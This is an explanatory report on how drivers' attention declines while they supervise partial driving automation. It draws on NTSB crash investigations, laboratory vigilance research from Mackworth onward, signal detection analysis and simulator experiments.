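# How drivers' attention declines when they supervise partial driving automation

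## What does partial automation ask of the driver?

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. The driver gives up most of the physical work of driving but must supervise a system that works correctly nearly all the time. Since the mid-2010s, when such cars first went on sale in large numbers, psychologists, road-safety researchers and crash investigators have been asking whether people can keep supervising for an hour or for months.

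### What the car does and what it leaves over

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centering. ACC holds a speed that the driver sets, slows the car to keep a gap behind slower traffic, and speeds up again when the lane clears. Lane centering uses a camera to track the painted lines and steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Either feature alone is a Level 1 system on the scale of SAE International, the engineering body whose levels US regulators have adopted. Together they make a Level 2 system, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors the road and the system. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, so the person may look away but must take over when prompted.

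Level 2 automation takes over the steady part of driving and leaves the irregular part to the driver. The driver has to spot hazards, notice when the system has missed one or misread the road, and then act, often without an alarm to prompt them.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), an investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows how little help a driver may get from partial automation. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged was traveling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. The driver of the car ahead of the Ford saw the Honda and swerved. Neither the Ford nor the man driving it braked or steered, and the Ford hit the Honda, killing the Honda's driver.

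Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate feature, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. The driver therefore has to brake in that situation. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

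These features have spread quickly. The best US count comes from *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a report by PARTS, a data-sharing project between the federal road-safety regulator and nine carmakers with about 80% of the US market. Tesla is not one of the nine. Among their 2023 models, 53.9% had lane centering, up from 0.8% in 2015, and 68.2% had ACC. The two worked together, which is what Level 2 means, in 33.8% of 2023 models, up from none in 2016. The 2023 figures cover only cars built by the end of July, and each carmaker judged which of its own models met the definitions. The figures also count features fitted at the factory, which drivers don't always switch on.

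### Hands and eyes, system by system

Every system discussed here requires the driver to watch the road the whole time. The systems differ in whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and in how the car checks on them.

Volvo's Pilot Assist, which several of the instrumented-car studies used, is a hands-on system, meaning the driver must keep hold of the wheel. The car checks this through the wheel. Tesla's Autopilot is also officially hands-on, and Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times while using Autosteer, its lane-centering feature. For years the only check was a sensor for turning force on the wheel, so a driver could satisfy it with a nudge while looking anywhere. Tesla has since made the cabin camera the main check and uses the force sensor when the camera cannot see well enough, as Notebookcheck reported. Most of the published research on Autopilot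 dates from before that change.

Super Cruise and BlueCruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions. Both track the driver's face with a camera, and Super Cruise adds a colored band on the steering wheel that glows red when the system classifies the driver as inattentive, according to Just Auto. The NTSB describes two modes in BlueCruise 1.0, the software on 2022 cars. Hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways, up to 80 mph. Hands-required mode works on any road with suitable lane markings, and a first warning appears after 15 seconds without force on the wheel. The car switches between the modes during a trip, so the driver also has to keep track of which one is on. In a ten-minute stretch recorded shortly before the San Antonio crash, the Ford switched among manual driving, ACC and BlueCruise, and twice dropped out of hands-free mode and prompted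 the driver to take the wheel.

Systems also differ in how they respond when the driver steers a little. BlueCruise stays on and lets the driver shift the car within its lane. Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centering the car, and the driver must then switch Autopilot back on. For *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Most believed that their own system stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did. Owners whose systems share the steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing a truck and trailer that touched the lane line, and 48% less likely when the truck was weaving. The owners were responding to video clips, so their answers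 show what they think they would do.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, automates the most driving. It makes turns, changes lanes and handles intersections on city streets as well as highways, but it is still Level 2. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused the company of misleading customers (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). An older edition of the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of Tesla's owner's manual called the feature "hands-on" and told drivers to hold the wheel. The New Zealand edition now requires a fully attentive driver, whom the cabin camera monitors, and the car prompts for force on the wheel only when the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms. The Dutch edition explicitly allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, but their hands must be empty and ready.

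What the driver must do now also depends on the country. The Dutch vehicle authority has approved a Tesla update with earlier warnings and a hands-on rule above 130 km/h, while US drivers may go hands-free at any speed, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. FSD version 15 began reaching US cars on November 21, 2026, and the driver must still watch the road at all times, as *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes. But the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), include "decreasing strictness" of driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. Since January 2026, new Teslas have come with only ACC, Electrek (2026) reported, and buyers who want the car to steer itself on the highway have to subscribe to FSD.

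"Drivers using partial automation" are therefore a less uniform group than the phrase suggests. A result from a 2020 Tesla with a force sensor may not apply to a 2026 Tesla with a camera, let alone to a Volvo.

### Lapses and choices

A driver can fail to watch the road through a lapse or by choice. In a lapse, the driver means to watch, and may even be looking straight ahead, but their mind wanders or they start to fall asleep, and they miss a hazard. A driver may also choose to pick up a phone, eat, or scroll through the touchscreen because the car seems to be handling the driving.

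The most extreme kind of lapse is falling asleep, which may have happened in October 2026 in Fairfield, California, when a Tesla drove through a highway closure and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though they have not confirmed that it was on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The second crash in the NTSB's investigation looks more like the result of a choice. A driver in Philadelphia, impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone, hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph with BlueCruise on, and two people died.

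Researchers need different evidence to identify a driver's choice to look away and a lapse in attention. Video can show the choice, since the phone or turned head is visible, but it mostly cannot show a lapse in a driver whose eyes are open and pointing forward. To find those lapses, researchers have to present the driver with something to detect and see whether the driver responds.

Lapses and deliberate inattention also call for different remedies. Attention reminders, lockouts and plain information about what the system cannot do are aimed at drivers who choose not to watch. Lapses are harder to prevent this way, because a driver who is already trying to watch gains little from being told to. Shorter periods of monitoring, or a system that leaves the driver something to do, are more plausible remedies for lapses. A camera that checks the driver's eyes may help with sleep but not with daydreaming.

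In real cases, it is not always clear whether a driver was distracted or drowsy. In San Antonio, the gaze record shows the driver looking back and forth at the center screen, where he was following directions to a charging station, and the NTSB attributed the crash to distraction. Yet the only photograph the cabin camera saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows his head on or near the headrest, with his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. Many researchers avoid the problem by using one broad term. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) uses "disengagement" to cover distraction, drowsiness and inattention. That is reasonable when the car's sensors cannot tell these states apart, but it can hide which one is getting worse.

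### How researchers measure attention

Researchers usually measure where drivers look by glance coding, in which trained coders watch video of the driver's face and mark where the eyes point. Mueller and colleagues filmed people driving Tesla Model 3s at 30 frames a second, and coders labeled glances, hands and secondary tasks frame by frame. A second coder then reviewed 30% of the segments, and a senior coder reviewed a further 10%. From such records, researchers can calculate the length of each off-road glance, the number of glances, and the total eyes-off-road time.

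Whether a driver counts as attentive can depend on which of these measures a researcher uses. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total, although none of his looks at the center screen lasted longer than about 1.6 seconds, which is unremarkable by itself. Ford's monitoring software counted only unbroken off-road looks of more than five seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds could restart the timer. It rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

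Secondary-task coding uses the same footage to record what the driver was doing, such as texting, eating, or adjusting the navigation. Coders usually categorize visual-manual tasks separately because they occupy the eyes and hands at once.

A detection response task measures spare attention, which video doesn't show. Every few seconds the driver sees a small light or feels a buzz and presses a button, and slow or missed presses mean less attention to spare. But a driver with attention to spare may still fail to notice a stopped car, and the regular signal may itself keep a bored driver awake. The most direct measure is to put a hazard in front of drivers and record whether and how fast they react, though this is mostly out of the question on a public road.

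Much of the evidence on missed hazards comes from simulators because experimenters can stage the same hazard at the same minute for every participant, randomly assign people to automated or manual driving, and let them fail safely. These experiments can show that automation causes a change in how drivers respond. They are much less reliable for estimating how large that change would be on real roads, since nobody can get hurt in a simulator and sessions rarely last more than an hour or two.

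In a field trial with lent cars, people drive on real roads in a car that researchers have fitted with cameras. The study by Mueller and colleagues is of this type, though it could also be called "naturalistic", since the 14 volunteers used the Teslas as their own for a month. None had used partial automation before, so the researchers could follow their habits from the first day. The group was small, and twelve of the 14 were men. The team also coded only the period from ten seconds before each attention reminder to ten seconds after, so the data cover little of the long quiet stretches in between.

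Naturalistic studies of owners record people driving their own cars as they please. These studies come closest to ordinary life and can run for a long time. But the drivers decide when to switch the system on, and they tend to do so on easy highways. If they also look at their phones more with the system on, the easy highway, rather than the system, may be the reason. Comparing driving on similar roads helps, but researchers can never be sure they have matched everything that matters.

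### Reading an odds ratio

Many of these studies report their results as odds ratios. In a hypothetical example, coders watch 200 short video clips, half with automation on and half with it off, and note whether the driver is holding a phone.

| | Phone in hand | No phone |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 20 | 80 |
| Automation off | 10 | 90 |

The odds of holding a phone are 20 to 80, or 0.25, with automation on, and 10 to 90, or about 0.11, with it off. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. Phone use has only doubled, from 10% to 20% of clips. The odds ratio always overstates the change in percentages somewhat, and the gap grows as the behavior becomes more common, so "2.25 times the odds" does not mean "2.25 times as often".

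Chance could produce some of that difference, and a confidence interval gives an idea of how much. The 95% interval for this table runs from 0.99 to 5.09. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio. This interval just includes 1, so the clips are compatible with no effect and also with a fivefold one. Ten times as many clips in the same proportions would leave the ratio at 2.25 but narrow the interval to between 1.7 and 2.9.

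That calculation treats every clip as independent, but clips in driving studies seldom are. Mueller and colleagues had 3,858 reminders from 1,233 trips, all from the same 14 people, and one driver who constantly uses a phone may account for hundreds of those reminders. Unless the analysis allows for differences between drivers, the interval will be too narrow. Even with a sound analysis, 14 people cannot represent everyone who owns such a car.

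## Why do people get worse at watching for rare events?

People who watch for rare signals in laboratory studies usually start to miss more of them within half an hour, even when they are trying not to. Psychologists were studying this effect, called the vigilance decrement, decades before cars could steer themselves. It is the main scientific reason to expect lapses from drivers who are trying to supervise partial automation well. Researchers still disagree about what declines, why, and how much of the decline would appear outside the laboratory.

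### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. They were extensively trained and had obvious reasons to concentrate, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Their shifts lasted eight hours, according to a short history of the subject by Noyes. In 1943 the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate the problem (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

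Mackworth built a stand-in for the radar screen. Participants watched a pointer travel around a blank white face. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes the pointer as moving 0.3 inches every second and occasionally 0.6 inches. Participants pressed a key when they saw this double jump, which an alert observer could see clearly. There were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, or about one in every hundred movements.

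The longest session lasted two hours. According to the National Academies, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the remaining hour and a half. Other laboratories soon found the same pattern at different levels of accuracy. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three early curves. One starts near 85% of signals detected and ends at about 75%, while the other two start at around 70% and end just above 50%.

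Mackworth also tried ways of stopping the decline. People who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely. Waiting for instructions by telephone made another group worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth warned them to expect more signals then. The warning made no difference, although the interruptions in the other two groups seem to have helped.

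Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals together. Nearly all of the decline in detection occurred within about 35 minutes. The decline was small for stationary signals and larger for moving ones such as Mackworth's pointer. Teichner attributed the larger decline partly to tired eyes. In later work, he concluded that at least half of the total decline occurred in the first 15 minutes.

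Teichner harshly criticized the studies, and none met his original criteria. Participants had hardly any practice. Few investigators had checked how often a fresh observer would detect the signal, so the initial detection rate was often a guess. Many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period when performance changed fastest.

### What makes the decline steeper

Later experimenters changed one feature of the task at a time. Faint or brief signals are harder to detect, and performance on them is less stable over a session. Longer signals are easier to detect, up to about four seconds. People also detect signals less reliably when signals are rare, and the effect lasts beyond the session. People who trained with frequent signals later do better than people who trained with rare ones, even when the signals become rare.

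The rate of events matters as much as the rate of signals. In the clock test, the observer has to inspect every movement of the pointer, although only one in a hundred is a signal. A faster stream of events produces more misses and a steeper decline, even when the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing also worsens performance, because observers can no longer rest briefly between events.

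Memory load is the other feature that recurs in this literature. Some tasks present everything needed for the judgment at once, such as two lights of different brightness, while others require observers to compare what they see or hear with a remembered standard. Raja Parasuraman's 1979 experiments tested both kinds of task at a slow rate of 15 events a minute and a fast rate of 30. For 45 minutes, listeners tried to detect either a tone inside a burst of noise or a slight increase in the loudness of a familiar tone. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations, but the listeners' ability to tell signals from non-signals fell only when they had to remember the standard loudness and the events came fast.

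Having more to watch does not always make performance decline faster. In one experiment, observers monitoring three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. The National Academies report calls this contradiction perplexing. It makes it hard to judge from laboratory results whether a busy road protects a driver better than an empty one.

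### Failing to see a signal and declining to report it

An observer may miss a signal because they cannot tell it from the background, or because they suspect one but are not sure enough to report it. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence of a signal, that signals give more on average than other events, and that the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. The response criterion is the amount of evidence an observer requires before reporting a signal.

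Researchers calculate both from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals that the observer reports as signals.

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A larger d' means better discrimination. A c of 0 is neutral, and a positive c means the observer is reluctant to report a signal.

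Take an invented observer whose hit rate falls from 0.88 to 0.70 during a watch:

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 0.88 | 0.05 | 2.82 | 0.24 |
| End of watch, if false alarms rise | 0.70 | 0.16 | 1.52 | 0.24 |
| End of watch, if false alarms fall | 0.70 | 0.011 | 2.81 | 0.88 |

The observer misses the same number of signals in both cases. If the false-alarm rate has risen to 0.16, signals and non-signals have become harder to tell apart, and the observer is as willing to respond as before. If it has fallen to 0.011, the observer can still tell them apart as well as before but has become more reluctant to press the key. Better visibility might help with the loss of sensitivity but would do less for the reluctance, which depends on what the observer expects and on the consequences of a mistake.

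Psychologists have disagreed about whether sensitivity falls or the criterion becomes stricter since they first applied signal detection theory to vigilance in 1963, when two papers reached opposite conclusions. By 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, judged that a stricter criterion was the consistent result and that a drop in sensitivity was unusual, and about 20% when it occurred. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found instead that sensitivity usually fell across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, with a mean effect size of 0.73, or roughly three quarters of the ordinary spread in scores.

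That disagreement arises partly because observers in these experiments make very few false alarms. Suppose our observer's false-alarm rate is one in a thousand at both the start and the end. If the hit rate falls from 0.88 to 0.70, the calculated d' drops by 0.65. But an observer who had only become more cautious could produce the same record, because a false-alarm rate already near zero has almost no room to fall.

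In 2016, Thomson and colleagues designed an experiment to address this problem. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the stream also included decoys, which were names of creatures without four legs. The decoys appeared as often as the targets and were similar enough to draw false alarms. When the researchers compared only targets with decoys, participants had become more cautious over time but no less able to tell the two apart. When the easy words were included, a loss of sensitivity appeared. Thomson and colleagues concluded that sensitivity loss has little basis in fact. Fraulini et al. (2017) objected to the paper's theory and methods. According to the 75-year review, the paper does pass over large parts of the literature, but a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artifact of very low false-alarm rates. In a large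 study by Luna and colleagues, the loss appeared only in people whose false-alarm rate was close to zero from the start.

### Lapses

Both measures assume that the observer is attending to the display. A person who daydreams for a fifth of the time doesn't respond during those lapses, whether or not a signal appears. If the observer in the earlier example did this, H would fall from 0.88 to about 0.70 and F from 0.05 to 0.04. The formulas would then give a d' of 2.29 and a c of 0.61, as if the observer had become less sensitive and more reluctant to respond, even though neither had changed while they were watching.

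McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, separated attention lapses from growing caution and loss of sensitivity. They varied the strength of the signals and estimated how often people responded at each strength in the first and last blocks of the session, which gives an S-shaped curve for each block. If people become more cautious, the whole curve shifts toward stronger signals. If they lose sensitivity, its slope becomes shallower. If their attention lapses, the top of the curve drops below 100%, because they miss even signals that are obvious to anyone paying attention. All three changes appeared among 99 young adults.

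Later studies have found little support for the loss of sensitivity. Gyles and colleagues (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online and compared the first and last four minutes. They found decisive evidence for more lapses, strong evidence for a stricter criterion and only weak evidence for a loss of sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, registered their plan in advance and also traced most of the decline to lapses and a stricter criterion. Because these replications come largely from the group that ran the original experiment, a test on other people's data is stronger evidence. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied the same analysis to 553 people who had done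 a different task, spotting an arrow slightly out of line with its neighbors. They too found changes in criterion and lapses but not in sensitivity. They suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to hold a standard in memory, and that their memory of it faded while their eyesight did not.

We can be fairly confident that people on a long watch lapse more often and become slower to call something a signal. Whether they also lose the ability to see signals seems to depend on the task.

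### Why attention gives way

Judi See counts about a dozen major theories of the decline, and none explains all the data. Three of them matter most for drivers.

Resource theory has had the broadest support. In this theory, attention draws on limited mental resources, and a continuous watch uses them faster than they can recover. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) set out the evidence in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. Ultrasound recordings show that blood flow in the brain changes as performance declines. People also report less engagement and more distress after a watch, especially a difficult one. Grier et al. (2003) used similar reports of high workload and stress to argue against the idea that observers simply become mindless. The theory fits the steeper decline at fast event rates and the full recovery after Mackworth's half-hour break. It fits less well with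 the sharp improvement after one telephone message, which could hardly have restored the resources. Researchers have also not settled what the resource physically is, though the blood-flow studies are an attempt to find out.

Underload theories instead attribute the decline to the task demanding too little. With almost nothing to do, people become less aroused and their minds drift to something more interesting. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) supports a link between drifting thoughts and declining performance over time, although an association cannot show which causes which. Underload theories don't easily explain why people rate these dull tasks as hard work, or why harder versions often produce a steeper decline.

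That difficulty may be smaller in a car. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of vigilance during partially automated driving, notes that drivers often report a lower workload after automated driving than after manual driving, whereas people report strain after a laboratory watch. The review describes "passive fatigue", in which the effort of staying attentive to an undemanding task uses up attention. This explanation uses the central idea of resource theory, so the two camps' explanations can be hard to tell apart by experiment.

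In 2013, Kurzban, Duckworth, Kable and Myers proposed the opportunity-cost account, in which the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else a person could be doing with the same mental processes, rather than the depletion of a resource. A long watch offers almost no reward from minute to minute, so the alternatives look steadily better and attention moves toward them. This would explain why feedback and interruptions help, since they make the task briefly worth attending to. Helton and Russell (2015) defend resource theory by replying that it concerns the specific mental processes a task uses, not the general willpower that many critics attack. Motivation also seems to help only a little, since the radar operators over the Bay of Biscay had strong reasons to find submarines and still missed them.

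Some of the growing caution may come from learning. People new to a vigilance task tend to expect too many signals, and they report fewer as they discover how rare the signals are. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation, which does not depend on fatigue. A driver whose car has handled every slowdown for months has even more reason to expect nothing to happen. Experiments on complacency have examined this effect directly.

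Most researchers now accept that several causes operate together. A uniquely human kind of boredom can't be the only cause, since jumping spiders show the same decline. In a comparison described in the 75-year review, the spiders' detection rate fell from about 0.57 to 0.40 over about 12 minutes, while people's fell from about 0.80 to 0.70. Caffeine reduced the spiders' decline.

### Does the decline carry over to real jobs?

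Since at least the 1960s, critics have doubted that laboratory findings about this decline apply to real jobs. The standard laboratory task imitates a 1940s radar screen, with a faint signal on a plain background and a single key to press. Airport screeners and air traffic controllers, by contrast, have practice, look at cluttered, changing displays, and have to act on what they find. Teichner thought that complex situations tended to produce less decline than simple ones, and most real jobs are complex.

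Making vigilance easier to measure can make an experiment less like real watchkeeping. The psychologist Harry Jerison recalled Don Norman advising experimenters to get observers to make more false alarms, so that signal detection theory would work properly. Jerison objected that people on watch seldom make false alarms, and that changing this might remove whatever made the task worth studying.

Defenders point to studies in more realistic settings, several of which Judi See collects. They vary a good deal in how well they answer the objection:

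- Pigeau and colleagues (1995) slipped simulated aircraft into the live air picture that military operators were monitoring for intrusions into Canadian airspace. There was no overall decline with time on task. One appeared only on the midnight shift.
- Donald and Donald (2011) had 42 surveillance-camera operators watch 90 minutes of realistic video from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third.
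- Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2013) put 30 ship's officers through eight days of four-hour watches in a realistic bridge simulator. They reacted more slowly and lapsed more often at the end of a watch than at the beginning.
- In a two-hour test by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people monitored a simulated air-traffic display and took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

Judi See's conclusion that realistic studies have produced no significant departure from the traditional findings seems too strong. The air-defense study comes closest to testing people at their own job, and its daytime result supports the critics. The ship's officers did worse at the end of each watch than at the start, but on a separate vigilance test that didn't measure whether they missed ships. The surveillance operators are better evidence, though a lapse in concentration isn't quite the same as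 a missed target, and their lapses did not rise steadily.

"See also" lists real failures, including nurses in Boston who tuned out a dying patient's alarms and airline pilots who overshot their destination by 150 miles. Such cases show that people on watch miss important things, but not that they miss more as the hours pass. Showing that would require knowing how often the same people caught such things earlier in the shift.

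The decline seems to be real outside the classic task, but smaller and less consistent. Time of day and fatigue seem to matter, and people may react more slowly rather than miss events.

### How a car differs from a clock

Judi See gives four defining features of the laboratory task. The watch is long and unbroken. The signals are infrequent and come without warning. They are weak, though visible to an alert observer. The observer's actions don't affect when or whether they appear.

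Highway driving with partial automation fits the first two closely. Hemmerich and colleagues use driving on a long, straight, quiet highway as their example of a vigilance task, and contrast it with rush-hour city traffic, which demands more active attention. Signals are much rarer in the car than in the laboratory. Mackworth's observers had one every 100 seconds on average. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of one relatively advanced partially automated car in which the driver had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 65 mph, that is once every 2.3 to 3.8 hours, which is longer than most laboratory sessions.

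Supervising a car fits the other two features poorly. A stopped vehicle is larger than a blip and stays in view, so a driver whose attention lapses for a second may get another chance to see it. That chance is brief at highway speed. The Ford in the San Antonio crash covered about 440 feet every four seconds. The driver can also influence events by slowing down, changing lanes or switching the system off, whereas Mackworth's observers could not control the pointer. And a driver has to watch an entire road without being told what the next signal will be.

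Drivers can notice a stopped car without relying much on memory, and sensitivity declined little on tasks of that sort in Parasuraman's experiments. Lapses and a stricter criterion therefore seem to be the more probable dangers. A driver with a stricter criterion would see the brake lights ahead but wait a little longer before acting, because the car usually handles the braking. Loss of sensitivity may be more likely when a fault develops gradually, such as lane centering that drifts toward the line, because the driver has to compare the car's position with a remembered one.

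Brooks (2024), in *Auditory Vigilance Decrement in Drivers of a Partially Automated Vehicle*, tried to apply McCarley and Yamani's approach in a driving simulator. Nine people either drove or supervised automation for four five-minute stretches while pressing a button when they heard high-pitched tones. Neither group got worse at detecting the tones. With only nine people and 20 minutes of testing, the study could easily have missed a real decline, and the tone task measures only the attention left over from driving or supervising.

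Drivers can also look away more freely than participants in vigilance experiments, who sit in front of a single display. Some experimenters have deliberately made it impossible for participants to look elsewhere, while most drivers have a phone within reach. If the opportunity-cost account is even partly right, the phone should become more tempting as an uneventful drive goes on.

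## Do drivers miss more hazards the longer they monitor a simulated automated car?

In most simulator experiments that track detection through a drive, drivers miss more hazards as time passes, and much of the decline comes within the first half hour. The size of the decline depends on how hard the hazards are to see. Detection can fall by a fifth when the task is demanding, while people watching for cars that stay in plain view may do about as well after an hour as at the start.

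### The Texas Tech experiments

Much of the simulator work builds on research by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton. In their *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people in a simulated automated car watched the road for 40 minutes for hazards that automation might fail to detect. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and distressing and found it hard to stay engaged, much as people do after laboratory vigilance tasks.

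*Underload on the Road* reports a small experiment, with 22 participants and 15 hazards per drive, or about four hazards in each ten-minute stretch. One miss would lower a person's score for that stretch by about 25 percentage points. Later experiments by the same group also showed a decline, which makes the decline credible, but its steepness in this first experiment is less certain. The experiment also had no manual driving for comparison, so it could not show that the automation caused the decline.

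The larger follow-up in 2019 tried to find out what causes the decline. According to KTTZ's *Studying the Safety of Self-Driving Cars*, 60 Texas Tech students with driver's licenses each spent 40 minutes in a closet-sized space with a steering wheel, pedals and three 27-inch monitors that wrapped 135 degrees around them. The researchers told them that the car would do the driving and that they would not need the wheel or the pedals. The students had to watch vehicles stopped at intersections and report only the dangerous ones, which stuck out into the driver's lane.

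Rice University, where DeLucia now worked, announced that detection in the first ten minutes was at best close to 88%, and that accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over the 40 minutes. It is unclear from the announcement whether those are relative falls or percentage points, but the difference is small. A group that started at 88% and lost 21 percent would end at about 70% if the fall is relative and 67% if it is in percentage points. Greenlee gave KTTZ a wider range for the group's experiments so far, with drops of 10 to 40 percent from a starting point of 80 or 90 percent.

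Drivers' initial performance matters as much as its later decline. Even the best group missed about one hazard in eight when they were ten minutes into the task, soon after receiving instructions.

When the researchers made events more frequent and their locations less predictable, detection declined more. Newton took this as evidence that the demands of the task, rather than complacency, caused the decline. DeLucia offered complacency as one possibility in the Rice announcement, but the result favors Newton's view, because an understimulated driver should have done better with more to do. Complacency could still contribute on an empty highway, where drivers face very little of the demand that worsened the decline in the experiment.

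### Automated against manual driving

People get worse at manual driving over time too, so the group next compared the two directly. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) had people do the same 40-minute hazard task while either driving or supervising. Vigilance declined more while supervising.

Two papers by other teams summarize the experiment differently. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hazards people detected fell in both conditions, but that only the automated condition brought more false alarms and a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell hazards from harmless events. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports no change over time in manual driving. The original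 paper's title fits the first account better, since a decline can be "more severe" under automation only if the manual drivers declined as well. Both accounts agree that drivers in the automated condition got worse over time.

The rise in false alarms is unusual. Supervisors reported more safely parked cars as dangerous while catching fewer of the dangerous ones, and neither growing caution nor lapses of attention can explain both changes. They seem to have become worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, a decline that recent laboratory studies have mostly failed to find. The manual drivers held steady on this measure even though they had to steer while watching for hazards.

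Automation may also slow hazard recognition regardless of how long a driver has been monitoring. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator study in which people drove only about six kilometres in each mode. They were slower to recognize hazards when the car was driving, and they overestimated how aware and ready they were. Six kilometres takes a few minutes, which is hardly long enough for vigilance to decline. A comparison made only at the end of a long drive would mix this immediate effect with the gradual one.

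### When the hazard stays in view

A 2025 experiment in Germany adapted the Texas Tech task and did not find the same fall in detection. Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people, with an average age of 27, complete two one-hour night drives at 80 km/h, one manual and one automated. Participants passed a white car beside the road every four to six seconds. Between 12% and 15% of the cars stuck out slightly into the lane, and participants pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one that did. In the manual drive, they also had to correct for gusts of wind.

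Accuracy was about 99% in both drives. There was no overall effect of time on reaction times, but supervisors responded faster than manual drivers for the first 20 minutes and then slowed to about the same speed. This difference in pattern between the modes was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and their reaction times did not differ reliably in any single ten-minute stretch.

The participants were plainly getting tired, however:

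- In the automated drive the measure of eyelid closure more than doubled between the first and last ten minutes. It rose in the manual drive too, but stayed lower throughout.
- Brain activity in the alpha band, which tends to increase with mental fatigue, was higher under automation and rose over time in both drives.
- On a seven-point sleepiness scale, the average went from 2.6 before driving to 4.7 after the automated hour and 4.3 after the manual one. The gap between the two drives could easily be chance.

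So supervision left people drowsier but had no clear effect on the hazard task. Scanlon and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy. Each parked car stayed visible for 3.5 seconds, until the driver passed it, whereas the hazardous car in an earlier experiment by Greenlee's group was visible for only 200 milliseconds. They point out that other studies with easy tasks, including *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (Körber, Cingel and colleagues, 2015), have also found steady reaction times, in some cases alongside physical signs of fatigue.

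How long each hazard stays visible probably explains much of the difference in results, since a one-second lapse can make a driver miss a hazard shown for a fifth of a second but not one shown for 3.5 seconds. Tests with very brief hazards detect lapses well, but they overstate how dangerous those lapses would be on a road where a stopped truck is visible from far off. The German task has the opposite weakness: nearly everyone scored near 100%, so it could not reveal a modest decline.

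The 99% may also overstate how well participants detected hazards. More than 85% of the cars were safe, so if the figure counts the safe cars that people correctly ignored, someone could miss about 9% of the dangerous cars and still score 98.8%. The figure is also an average for the whole hour, so it cannot show whether misses became more common toward the end.

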